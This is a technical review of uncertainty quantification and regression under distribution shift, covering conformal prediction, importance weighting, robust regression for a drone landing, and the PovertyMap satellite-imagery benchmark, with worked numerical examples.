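The air-quality dataset is closest to how people use such models. From March 2004 to April 2005, a cheap device with five gas sensors stood next to a certified analyser on a city road in Italy. The models estimate the carbon monoxide concentration from the sensor readings, temperature and humidity, so that the cheap device could replace the analyser. Lawal and colleagues trained the models on the data from before December 2004 and applied them to the 2,573 hours of usable data that followed.

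For each input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter hours fell outside the training range. But the relation between sensor readings and carbon monoxide had changed, because cold weather and ageing affect the sensors.

Lawal and colleagues tracked the coverage of four methods month by month in one of the runs. On held-out hours from before December, all four had coverage of 93 to 97%. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69 to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77 to 84% for the deep ensemble, and 86 to 93% for the conformal quantile method. Coverage was already low in December, so an operator who had checked the device every month until November would have had no reason to expect the drop.

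The Gaussian processes were the worst methods here, although they had the best average coverage under extrapolation. Their intervals widen with distance from the training inputs, and the winter inputs were close to them. As with the used-car prices, only new measurements of the outcome can reveal the change. Gibbs and Candès proposed conformal methods for this situation in 2021, which adjust the interval width as new measurements arrive. Lawal and colleagues did not include one, and nobody knows yet how few measurements would be enough for this sensor.

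### Tuning does not carry over

Lawal and colleagues tuned the models for all these results. For each run, they set aside a fifth of the training rows, tried up to 12 settings per method and kept the one with the lowest Winkler score on those rows. The Winkler score of a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, so it penalizes both wide intervals and misses. An interval from 20 to 24 scores 4 if the outcome is 23, and 4 + 40 × 1 = 44 if the outcome is 25.

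If tuning works, settings that improve the score on held-out training rows should also improve it on the test data. Lawal and colleagues checked this in 280 cases, covering eight methods, seven datasets and five seeds.

| Test data | Correlation between validation gain and test gain | Cases in which tuned settings beat the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
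| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, the tuned settings were no better than the defaults on average. With the default settings throughout, average coverage was between 37% and 73%, much the same as with tuning. However, tuning greatly improved some individual results and greatly worsened others. Tuning the kernel raised the conformal Gaussian process's coverage on the buildings from 25% to 72% and cut its Winkler score by 60%. On the naval data, tuning lowered the same model's coverage from 100% to 54% and more than quintupled its Winkler score.

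Testing a kernel on rows held out from among the training data shows little about how it behaves beyond that data. Lawal and colleagues recommend reporting several kernels or network designs when a model has to extrapolate. However, they held out rows at random and did not try holding out the edge of the training range, which *Beyond Limits* proposes.

### Methods that widen intervals for unfamiliar inputs

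Some recent methods are designed to increase uncertainty as inputs move away from the training data. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) uses a standard toy problem, the curve y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. A model trains on 40 points between −4 and 4 and predicts from −8 to 8. At x = 4 the curve is at 64 with a slope of 48, so a straight continuation reaches 256 at x = 8, where the true value is 512. That error is about 85 times the noise's standard deviation, so an interval that reflects only noise would not contain the outcome.

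The method forms a band from the outermost predictions of an ensemble instead of averaging them. It then calibrates the band with a conformal procedure that uses distance from the training data and includes enough points near the edge of the training range. In the toy test, the band contained the observations far beyond the training data, while the intervals of a network that predicts a mixture of normal distributions did not. This is encouraging, but the toy test is a single smooth curve with one input, which is much easier than the yacht dataset.

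Ordinary methods sometimes predict well outside the training range. In *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a network that predicts how a material responds to stretching closely followed the true response beyond the largest strain in the training data. The researchers still warn that its prediction intervals mainly reflect noise, and they recommend collecting new data at higher strains.

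In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 1,375 out-of-distribution tasks from six materials datasets, mostly by holding out groups of similar or unusual materials. They trained 12 kinds of graph neural network with Monte Carlo dropout and evidential regression, in which one network outputs four numbers for each input: a prediction, α, β and ν. The estimated noise variance is β/(α − 1), and dividing it by ν gives the epistemic variance, which measures uncertainty about the mean. With α = 3, β = 4 and ν = 0.5, the noise variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 4. Averaging these quantities over 50 dropout passes gave the uncertainty score that correlated best with the errors in most tasks.

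Tan and colleagues also report that training this way reduced prediction errors by 70.6%. The abstract gives this figure as an average, but the introduction gives it as the upper limit on three datasets. Their uncertainty scores, like the 0.65 for the deep ensemble, measure how well the model ranks its errors, but the deep ensemble's failure was not in ranking.

A standard Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it with the training data, and neither step uses the new input. In VIDS, the method Slavutsky and Blei (2025) present in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, the prior also depends on the new input.

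A feature that never varies in training shows why this could matter. Suppose a linear model has an intercept b₀ and a coefficient b₂ for a feature that equals 0.5 in every training example, and the data require b₀ + 0.5·b₂ = 3. The pairs (b₀, b₂) = (3, 0), (0, 6) and (−7, 20) fit equally well, but if the feature is 1.5 in a new example, they predict 3, 9 and 23. The new input is therefore enough to show that the choice between these pairs matters, even before its outcome is measured. VIDS uses this information to adjust which weights count as plausible.

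VIDS has to learn how to make this adjustment without any shifted data, so Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random samples from the training set. A small sample often differs from the whole by chance, for instance by including too many old houses, and so imitates a shift. Training rewards good performance on all the samples and penalises large differences in performance between them. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the data met in use, provided those data lie inside the support of the training data. Resampling can't produce a building with 40% glazing from buildings with at most 25%, so VIDS is better suited to soft shifts than to extrapolation.

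In a simulated regression whose noise grows with the input, Slavutsky and Blei trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0 and 1. Their method, VIDS, had an error of 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best of three other methods. It was also the only one whose uncertainty grew in the right way. They then tested it on real data about house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. They split each dataset into two clusters, and took 90% of the training data from one and 90% of the test data from the other. VIDS had the lowest average error on all three datasets. But these tests measured only its point predictions, so they don't show whether its intervals would contain, for example, the true strength of the concrete 95% of the time.

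## Comparing new inputs with training inputs for airfoil noise and a landing drone

Users of a regression model usually have the new inputs before the outcomes. For example, an architect knows a design's glazing ratio before it is built. Comparing the new inputs with the training inputs can show which predictions are based on many similar examples and which on none. Two families of methods make this comparison with the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of inputs in use and p is their density in training. Importance weighting gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Robust regression moves predictions towards a cautious default where training examples are rare.

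### Weighting the training errors

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying each training example's contribution to the loss by its density ratio. Write e(x) for the expected squared error of a model at x. Then the error in use is

U(f) = ∫ q(x) e(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · w(x) · e(x) dx

so the weighted average of the training errors estimates the error in use.

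Suppose half the cars in the used-car dealer's training data are under five years old, but only a tenth of the cars in the poorer town are. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the younger cars and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the older ones. If a model's average squared error is 1 on the younger cars and 4 on the older ones, the unweighted training error is 2.5. The weighted training error is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 4 = 3.7. This equals the error in the poorer town, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4.

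Weighting can also change which function fits best. For example, suppose the training examples lie on the curve y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best straight line is 4x − 2, which gives 10 at x = 3 and 14 at x = 4, where the true values are 9 and 16. If half the new inputs are 3 and half are 4, those two examples each get a weight of 2.5 and the others get 0. The best line is then 7x − 12, which is exact at both points.

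Shimodaira showed that weighting is relevant when the model can't represent the true relation, as when a line is fitted to a parabola. With enough data, the full density ratio then gives the best weights, according to the review in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026). If the true relation is a line, the weighted and unweighted fits both approach it as the data grows, and weighting only adds noise. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that flexible models can also have the wrong form, for example when the model is limited to smooth functions and the true function is not smooth.

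Weighting doesn't help with extrapolation because it assumes that every new input lies inside the training support, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes. No training building has 40% glazing, so there is no training error at 40% to weight.

### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

In practice, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), but the weights require only their ratio. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes how to estimate this ratio by training a classifier, without outcomes, to tell new inputs from training inputs. Kang and colleagues used the same idea to measure how unfamiliar an image was.

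Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 new ones, and the classifier gives some input x a probability of 8/9 of being new. The odds are 8 to 1, so inputs like x are eight times as common in use as in training, and w(x) = 8. In general,

w(x) = [P(new | x) / P(training | x)] × (number of training inputs / number of new inputs)

The last factor is the same for every x, so it cancels whenever only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

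Kernel mean matching, another estimator, looks for weights on the training inputs that make the weighted averages of many functions equal to their averages over the new inputs. Kimura and Hino (2024) warn in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that density-ratio estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy they describe is to build a chain of intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbours. A ratio of 1,000 can then be calculated from three ratios of 10, which are easier to estimate.

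With a classifier, the difficulty arises when probabilities are close to 1. A probability of 0.99 gives odds of 99 and one of 0.999 gives odds of 999, so a tiny error in the probability can change a weight tenfold. Tibshirani and colleagues found that a random forest returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases. They therefore limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

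### How a few large weights use up the sample

Even exact weights can ruin an estimate. If n errors are independent and equally noisy, with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²/n*, where

n* = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size n* is the number of equally weighted points that would give the same precision. For five examples with weights of 8, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum of the weights is 11 and the sum of their squares is 66.5, so n* = 121/66.5 = 1.8. This is far below five because the first example carries 73% of the weight. An error of 10 in its outcome would move the weighted average by 7.3 and an unweighted average by 2.

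Kimura and Hino describe two ways to soften the weights. Shimodaira's version raises each weight w to a power λ between 0 and 1. A later version, relative weighting, replaces w with w/(1 − λ + λw), which never exceeds 1/λ. The table shows both versions for the five examples, with λ = 0.5.

| Weights | Values | Share of the first example | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 5 |
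| Full density ratio | 8, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 73% | 1.8 |
| Square root of the ratio | 2.8, 1, 1, 0.71, 0.71 | 45% | 3.5 |
| Relative weights | 1.8, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 | 35% | 4.3 |

Softening the weights makes the estimate more stable, but it no longer targets exactly the error on the new inputs. The best degree of softening depends on how wrong the model's form is, which is usually unknown. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore fits linear regressions with several degrees of weighting and averages them. If the linear form is correct, the average moves towards the unweighted fit as the data grow.

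The same weights can correct the held-out errors that researchers use to choose between models. Kimura and Hino show that this method, importance-weighted cross-validation, is almost unbiased under covariate shift, but they also cite 2016 experiments in which estimates of the weighted error were consistently too low. The method wouldn't have solved the tuning problem that Lawal and colleagues found under hard shift, because the density ratio is unbounded there.

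### Weighted conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction requires the new error to be equally likely to have any rank among the held-out errors. Tibshirani and colleagues extended it to covariate shift by weighting the ranks.

Suppose we have 99 held-out examples and one new one, all mixed together, and want the probability that example i is the new one. For that to be so, example i must have come from the distribution in use and the others from the training distribution. The density of this arrangement is q(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) over the other 99, which equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) over all 100. The product is the same for every i. So are the densities of the outcomes given the inputs, because covariate shift leaves them unchanged. The probability is therefore

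w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x₁₀₀))

To form a 95% interval, the researcher sorts the held-out errors from smallest to largest, adds up these probabilities until they reach 0.95, and takes the error at that point as the half-width. The new example's own error is unknown, so it counts as infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove that such an interval contains the true outcome with at least 95% probability, for any model and any sample size. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the relation between input and outcome is the same in training and in use, and that every input met in use could also have occurred in training. It also assumes that the density ratio is known, at least up to a constant factor. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over inputs.

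The airfoil experiment used 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, a linear regression was fitted to a quarter of the data, another quarter served as held-out examples, and the rest was used for testing. To create a shift, the test data were resampled so that low frequencies and large values of one thickness measure became more common. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that the prediction intervals should contain the true noise level 90% of the time.

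| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True density ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated with logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated with a random forest | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than without, because weighting reduces the effective sample size. When Tibshirani and colleagues cut the held-out set to that effective size and ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, coverage varied about as much as it had with weights. The random-forest weights also produced some much longer intervals.

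The experiment is a favourable case because it has only five features, the shifted data lie inside the support of the training distribution by construction, and the true density ratio has exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. *KMM-CP* (2026) replaces the classifier with a version of kernel mean matching, but its guarantee still requires that every input it is applied to could have occurred in training.

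### When the interval becomes infinite

Suppose all 99 held-out examples have a weight of 1. If the new input also has a weight of 1, the total is 100, and the half-width is the 95th smallest held-out error. At a weight of 3, the total is 102, and 95% of that is 96.9, so the half-width is the 97th smallest error. At a weight of 5, it is the largest of the 99 errors. At a weight of 6, the held-out errors make up only 99/105 = 94.3% of the total, so reaching 95% requires counting the infinite error, which makes the interval infinite.

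For a 95% interval, the method abstains, meaning it returns no finite interval, if a new input's weight exceeds one nineteenth of the total held-out weight. When that total is 99, the limit is 99/19, or about 5.2. The inputs on which the method abstains are always the ones with the largest weights, which are the least familiar.

### Results on the seven engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues included weighted conformal prediction as the twelfth method in their benchmark. They combined it with quantile regression and estimated the ratio with logistic regression. The table shows how often the method abstained and its coverage on the remaining inputs, for a target of 95%.

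| Dataset | Effective sample, soft shift | Abstained, soft shift | Coverage, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
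| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% for the five datasets that require extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues consider this appropriate, since no finite interval has a guarantee there. On the concrete data, though, it returned intervals for about eight inputs per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. The true density ratio was infinite for those inputs, but a smooth classifier can estimate a finite ratio.

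The effective sample size is a poor indicator of this kind of error. For concrete, it was higher under hard shift (60) than under soft shift (38), because the calculation includes only the held-out examples, not the weight of the new input.

Under soft shift, abstention follows the effective sample size. The benchmark's soft shift gives a row one standard deviation above average a weight of 4.5, and one a standard deviation below average a weight of 0.22. Datasets with many held-out rows can handle this 20-fold difference, but the yacht data has too few. Even without shift, the method abstained on 31% of the yacht test points.

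Better estimates of the weights would not help much. Lawal and colleagues knew the true density ratio for six of the datasets and repeated the soft-shift test with it. The method abstained on 28% of inputs with the exact weights and 26% with the estimated ones, and its coverage hardly changed.

On the same six datasets, weighted intervals covered 95% of outcomes on average and 92% in the worst subgroup, while unweighted intervals covered 91% and 83%. Part of this gain may come from the weighted method skipping the least familiar inputs, which the unweighted method had to include. The skipped inputs still have to be handled, and Lawal and colleagues suggest a conservative default, an engineering margin, human review or a new measurement.

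### Robust regression as a game against the worst case

Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, objected that reweighting relies on strong assumptions that are "highly extrapolative and can often err greatly in practice". Their alternative is a method that returns a wide predicted distribution where training data are rare. ("Robust" here refers to gaps in the training data, not to outliers or small groups.)

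The method treats prediction as a game. A statistician chooses a predicted distribution f(y | x) for each input, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true one, g(y | x). The opponent tries to make the statistician's loss on the inputs in use as large as possible, but g must fit the training data. Specifically, certain averages under g, such as the average of y² and of y times each feature, must match the training examples to within a small tolerance. The statistician looks for the f that makes the worst case as small as possible:

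min over f, max over g, of E[log f₀(y | x) − log f(y | x)], with x drawn from q and y from g

Here f₀ is a default distribution that the statistician fixes in advance. If f equals f₀ everywhere, the loss is 0 whatever the opponent does, so the best f can't have a worst-case loss above 0. Departing from the default can lower the worst-case loss only where the training averages restrict the opponent. Those averages are over training inputs, so they don't restrict the opponent where p(x) is zero.

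Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, give the solution when the default is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Write r(x) = p(x)/q(x), which is the importance weight turned upside down, and m(x) for the regression that the method fits where training data are plentiful. The prediction is a normal distribution with

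variance σ²(x) = 1 / (a·r(x) + 1/σ₀²)

mean μ(x) = σ²(x) · (a·r(x)·m(x) + μ₀/σ₀²)

where a is a positive constant fitted to the training data. The mean is a weighted average of the fitted regression and the default, and the weight on the regression shrinks with r(x).

For example, suppose the default heating load is 19 with a standard deviation of 3, a = 1, and the fitted regression predicts 25 for some building.

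| Training density relative to density in use, r(x) | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 19.5 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 19 | 3 |

Far from the training data, the robust method returns to a default prediction, as a Gaussian process does, but the density ratio r(x) sets the rate instead of a kernel. An input that is 100 times as common in use as in training would get an importance weight of 100 and could dominate a weighted fit. In the robust method it gets r(x) = 0.01, so the prediction there is close to the default.

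### Learning to land a drone faster

In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a drone that must learn to land quickly without crashing. The standard equations of motion describe most of the drone's behaviour, but close to the ground the air flow changes the forces on it in ways that are hard to model, which is known as the ground effect. A regression model can learn the missing force from flight data, but collecting data on fast landings requires making them, which is dangerous until the model is accurate.

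The drone therefore starts with slow trajectories and works up. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every trajectory in a fixed pool, the model predicts the missing force and its standard deviation along the path.
2. The largest standard deviation on the path, multiplied by a constant β, serves as a bound on the model's error.
3. A theorem about the controller converts this error into a maximum distance between the planned path and the actual one.
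4. The algorithm discards every trajectory whose worst case would hit the ground too fast.
5. The drone flies the fastest remaining trajectory, and the model retrains with the new data.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the expected squared error in use. As in the bound with κ, the largest density ratio multiplies a term that depends on the training data and the model. Usually nobody controls that ratio, but here the algorithm chooses its next inputs, so it can keep the ratio small by keeping each trajectory close to earlier ones.

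Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations, using a neural network for the regression. In the first, a pendulum had to follow a swinging motion in an unknown wind, and its tracking error fell from round to round. In the second, the drone landed slowly at first and faster in later landings, and stayed within the safety limit. It landed faster with the neural network than with Gaussian processes using either of two kernels. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian processes needing a well-chosen kernel, which they found hard to tune for forces in three dimensions.

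The evidence for safety is weaker than the theorems suggest. Liu and colleagues did not compute the error bound in the experiments. Instead, they set β, the number of predicted standard deviations allowed for error, to 1 for the drone and 0.5 for the pendulum. If the errors are normal with the predicted standard deviation, only 68% of them lie within one standard deviation and 38% within half of one, although taking the largest value on the path adds some margin. The simulated ground effect also came from a ReLU network trained on real flights, so the simulator would itself be extrapolating for landings faster than those flights.

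Guo and colleagues later used robust regression to predict how well a new decision rule would perform, using records collected under an old one. Suppose a shop's website showed product B to 10% of visitors, and a new rule would show it to 90%. For product B, r = 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the predicted revenue stays near a cautious default. For product A, which goes from 90% to 10%, r = 9, so the prediction depends mainly on the records. The method beat the alternatives in more than 90% of 360 test settings in which only the rule changed. When the mix of visitors also changed, it beat them in more than 72%.

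### The cost of caution

The default can be a poor prediction, and with many features the robust method may return it for almost every input. Suppose an input's density in training is 0.8 times its density in use on each of 20 independent features. The joint ratio is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, so the prediction is nearly the default, although no single feature looks unusual. The importance weight is the inverse of this ratio, about 87.

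*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) lets the modeller make predictions less cautious by adding assumptions about how particular groups of features generalise. The predictions are then only as reliable as those assumptions.

Using too few training averages can also leave predictions highly certain on much of the training data and too uncertain on the new data. Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017) found this for the classification version in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*. The regression formula has a similar tendency. In the table above, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 where r(x) is 10, although covariate shift does not change the noise in the outcomes.

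A cautious default isn't always safe either. The default in the heating example has the same mean and standard deviation as the earlier Gaussian process's prior, so it could also miss the true load of a building with 90% glass. The drone's algorithm started with the default assumption that the missing force was around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a much stronger ground effect could have caused a crash on the first flight, before there were any data.

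*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) combines importance weighting with the robust approach.

### Changes that the inputs do not show

Importance weighting, weighted conformal prediction and robust regression assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If a shortage raises used-car prices but leaves the mix of cars unchanged, a classifier can't distinguish this year's cars from last year's, so every density ratio is about 1. Weighted conformal prediction then gives the same intervals as last year, and robust regression predicts last year's prices with the same confidence.

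The turbofan and air-quality tests in the benchmark contain shifts of this kind. Weighted conformal prediction returned intervals for 63% of the turbofan inputs, covering 97% of their outcomes, and for 32% of the winter sensor readings, covering 95%. Lawal and colleagues point out that this coverage is not guaranteed, because reweighting the inputs cannot correct a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

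Some methods guard against changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Guo and colleagues describe approaches that consider every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes within a certain distance of the training data, and argue that these approaches can be too cautious to be useful. Robust regression is less cautious, partly because it assumes that the relation stays the same.

Other remedies are possible once new outcomes have been observed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a conformal method by Barber and colleagues that uses weights fixed in advance, for example to favour recent measurements. According to Lawal and colleagues, the method's loss of coverage is bounded by an amount that depends on how far the weighted data differ from the new data.

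If the held-out outcomes come from the new conditions, the ordinary conformal guarantee applies whatever has changed, but the intervals may be wide. Suppose the dealer records ten sales during the shortage, and the old model's predictions are too low by between €1,700 and €2,300. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the largest error, so every interval extends €2,300 either side of the prediction. Adding the average error of €2,000 to each prediction first reduces the half-width to roughly €300.

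When the model is unbiased, using the average error adds unnecessary noise, because the average comes from only a few noisy errors. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) develops a score that stays close to the plain absolute error when the new errors centre on zero, and switches to distance from the average when they clearly don't. In tests on tables and images, its intervals were about as good as those of standard methods when there was no shift, and substantially narrower when there was one. The dealer would need at least nine new sale prices for a finite 90% interval.

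## Poverty maps for countries missing from the training data

Measuring a country's wealth takes a household survey, and in most African countries at least four years pass between national surveys of consumption or assets, according to *WILDS* (2020). The paper introduced a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, PovertyMap, tests whether a model can estimate wealth from satellite images in countries missing from its training data.

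### The task and the score

PovertyMap covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. Each input is a satellite image with eight channels, seven from Landsat and one for the brightness of lights at night. The outcome is an asset wealth index, a single number that summarises survey answers about what households own. National averages range from −0.4 to +0.8.

Researchers train the model on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries, tune it on four or five others, and test it on another four or five. They repeat this with five different splits of the countries and average the results.

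PovertyMap scores models by Pearson's correlation r between predicted and actual wealth. Towns are richer than the countryside, so a model can reach a high r just by recognising towns. Suppose two rural places have wealth −1.5 and −0.5, and two urban places have 0.5 and 1.5. A model that predicts −1 for every rural place and 1 for every urban one gets r = 0.89 across all four places, but it can't tell which rural place is poorer. The benchmark therefore computes r separately for urban and rural places and takes the lower value.

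The WILDS researchers trained an image network, ResNet-18, on squared error.

| Training and test data | r, all places | r, rural | r, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on new images from the training countries | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Tested on unseen countries | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Tested on those same countries, after training on a sample from all 23 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The benchmark's score, the lower of urban and rural r, fell from 0.57 on countries in the training data to 0.45 on unseen countries. When the same number of training images was spread over all 23 countries, the score on those same unseen countries was 0.60 (last row), so they are not harder in themselves.

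The drop may be partly because the model no longer has training images from places near the test villages. WILDS splits the images within each country at random, so a test image can overlap a training image of a nearby village, which helps a model that memorises. Yeh and colleagues, who collected the original data, prevented this overlap and found a much smaller drop.

The signs of wealth in satellite images can also differ between countries. Metal roofs indicate richer households than thatched ones in Kenya and Uganda, but the WILDS paper notes that the reverse could be true elsewhere, which would be a conditional shift.

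### What the Huber loss protects against

Researchers use the word "robust" for several unrelated properties. In classical statistics, a robust fit is one that a few extreme outcomes can't distort. The robust regression in the drone experiments returns a cautious default prediction where training data are rare. Group-robust training focuses on reducing the error of whichever group has the largest error, and other methods search for features or relations that stay the same across groups.

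The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, is robust in the classical sense. For an error e and a chosen threshold δ, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ

δ·|e| − δ²/2 if |e| > δ

Beyond δ the loss grows in a straight line, so a single outcome can pull on the fit only with limited force.

In five invented villages, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of every ten roofs are metal, and each village's wealth equals that number. A surveyor mistakenly records the middle village's wealth as 12 instead of 2. If x is the number of metal roofs out of ten, minimizing squared error gives the line x + 2, while minimizing the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives x + 0.25, which is almost the true relation, wealth = x.

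In a country outside the training data, cheap metal sheets cover poor homes too. A village there has nine metal roofs out of ten and a wealth of 2, but the Huber fit predicts 9.25. If the surveyor corrects the mistake, fitting with either loss gives exactly the line x, which predicts 9. The remaining error of 7 doesn't come from outliers, so limiting their influence can't reduce it.

### Training for the worst group

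Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g, the objective is

min over f, max over g, of L_g(f)

The worst group can change during training, so the algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020 keeps a weight q_g for each group. The weights start out equal, and a common version repeats three steps:

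1. Draw a batch of examples and compute each group's average loss L_g.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted sum of the losses, Σ q_g L_g.

If three countries start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, one round with η = 1 raises the weight of the highest-loss country from 33% to 49% and lowers the weight of the lowest-loss country to 22%.

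Group DRO can have the opposite effect to the Huber loss. Suppose the wealth of 12 is correct because the middle village is a mining town, and that this town forms its own group. Group DRO then fits the line x + 5, which is off by 5 for every village, including the mining town. The Huber line is off by 9.75 for the mining town and by 0.25 for the others.

### Looking for what is stable across countries

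Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, penalises a model if its features would need a different final layer in each country. The usual version multiplies the model's prediction f(x) by a number w, and the penalty for each country is the squared slope of that country's loss with respect to w at w = 1. The slope is zero if no rescaling would improve that country's predictions.

For example, suppose a model predicts wealth from roofs alone, and its squared predictions average 1 in every country. If the best multiplier is 1.2 in one country and 0.5 in another, the slopes are 2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.4 and 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the penalties are their squares, 0.16 and 1. A prediction from paved roads that needs no rescaling in either country has no penalty, so training favours roads over roofs.

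CORAL compares the features in the network's last layer instead. For each pair of countries, it penalises differences in the features' averages and in their covariances (how the features vary together).

Training a model to produce similar features for every country, as CORAL does, can remove real information about wealth. The last layer computes predicted wealth as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so two countries with identical average features get identical average predictions, even though their true averages can differ by as much as 1.2 on the wealth index. The WILDS researchers tried several penalty strengths for CORAL and IRM and selected the weakest for both.

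### Scores against plain training

*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) repeated the comparison. The table shows the lower of the urban and rural r values on unseen countries.

| Method | WILDS researchers | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| IRM | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Group DRO | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Scores in the first comparison varied by about 0.06 from one split of the countries to another, so the small differences could be due to chance. But no special method beat plain training in either test.

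In the first comparison, the groups were countries. In the second, they were urban and rural places, the same groups that the benchmark scores, but group DRO still did no better. One possible reason is that group DRO reduces squared error, while the benchmark measures correlation.

Adding satellite images without wealth data may not help much. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added 261,396 of them from the same 23 countries as the labelled images. Across the eight datasets that it extended with unlabelled data, many methods designed to use such data did no better than plain training.

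### Why the worst known country is a poor guide to an unknown one

If a model trained with group DRO has an average loss of 0.4 on its worst training country, its average loss is at most 0.4 on any mixture of the training countries. A country where metal roofs indicate poverty isn't such a mixture, so this guarantee doesn't limit the model's loss there.

Focusing on the training country with the highest loss may also be a mistake, because that loss may come from noise in its survey, which no model can predict. Group DRO would still raise that country's weight and lower the weights of countries where the model could learn something.

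*Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmark results that fit this account. It uses a version of PovertyMap in which some combinations of country and wealth level have no training examples. Group DRO reduced the average absolute error in the worst country from 0.679 to 0.648, but on the combinations without training examples its error was 0.757, compared with 0.744 for plain training. Both differences are small, and the second could be chance.

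A deeper problem is the small number of countries. If the training data come from a poor country with red soil and a rich country with dark soil, the model can learn that dark soil means wealth. More villages from the same two countries would not correct this, but data from a poor country with dark soil would. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, prove for linear regression that models generalise poorly when there are fewer training groups than features that vary from group to group. PovertyMap is likely to be in this situation, because landscapes probably differ in more ways than its 14 training countries can cover. IRM has the same difficulty, because a relation can be stable across 14 countries and fail in the next.

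### How strong plain training can be

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image-classification datasets under the same conditions, with three ways of choosing settings. Plain training, carefully implemented, matched or beat the best results on all seven datasets, although earlier papers had reported gains for many of the other algorithms.

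They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Outcomes from the unseen group are unavailable for tuning, and in the engineering benchmark, settings tuned on the training side did not carry over to extrapolation. The WILDS researchers tune on a separate set of countries, which at least imitates the shift to unseen countries.

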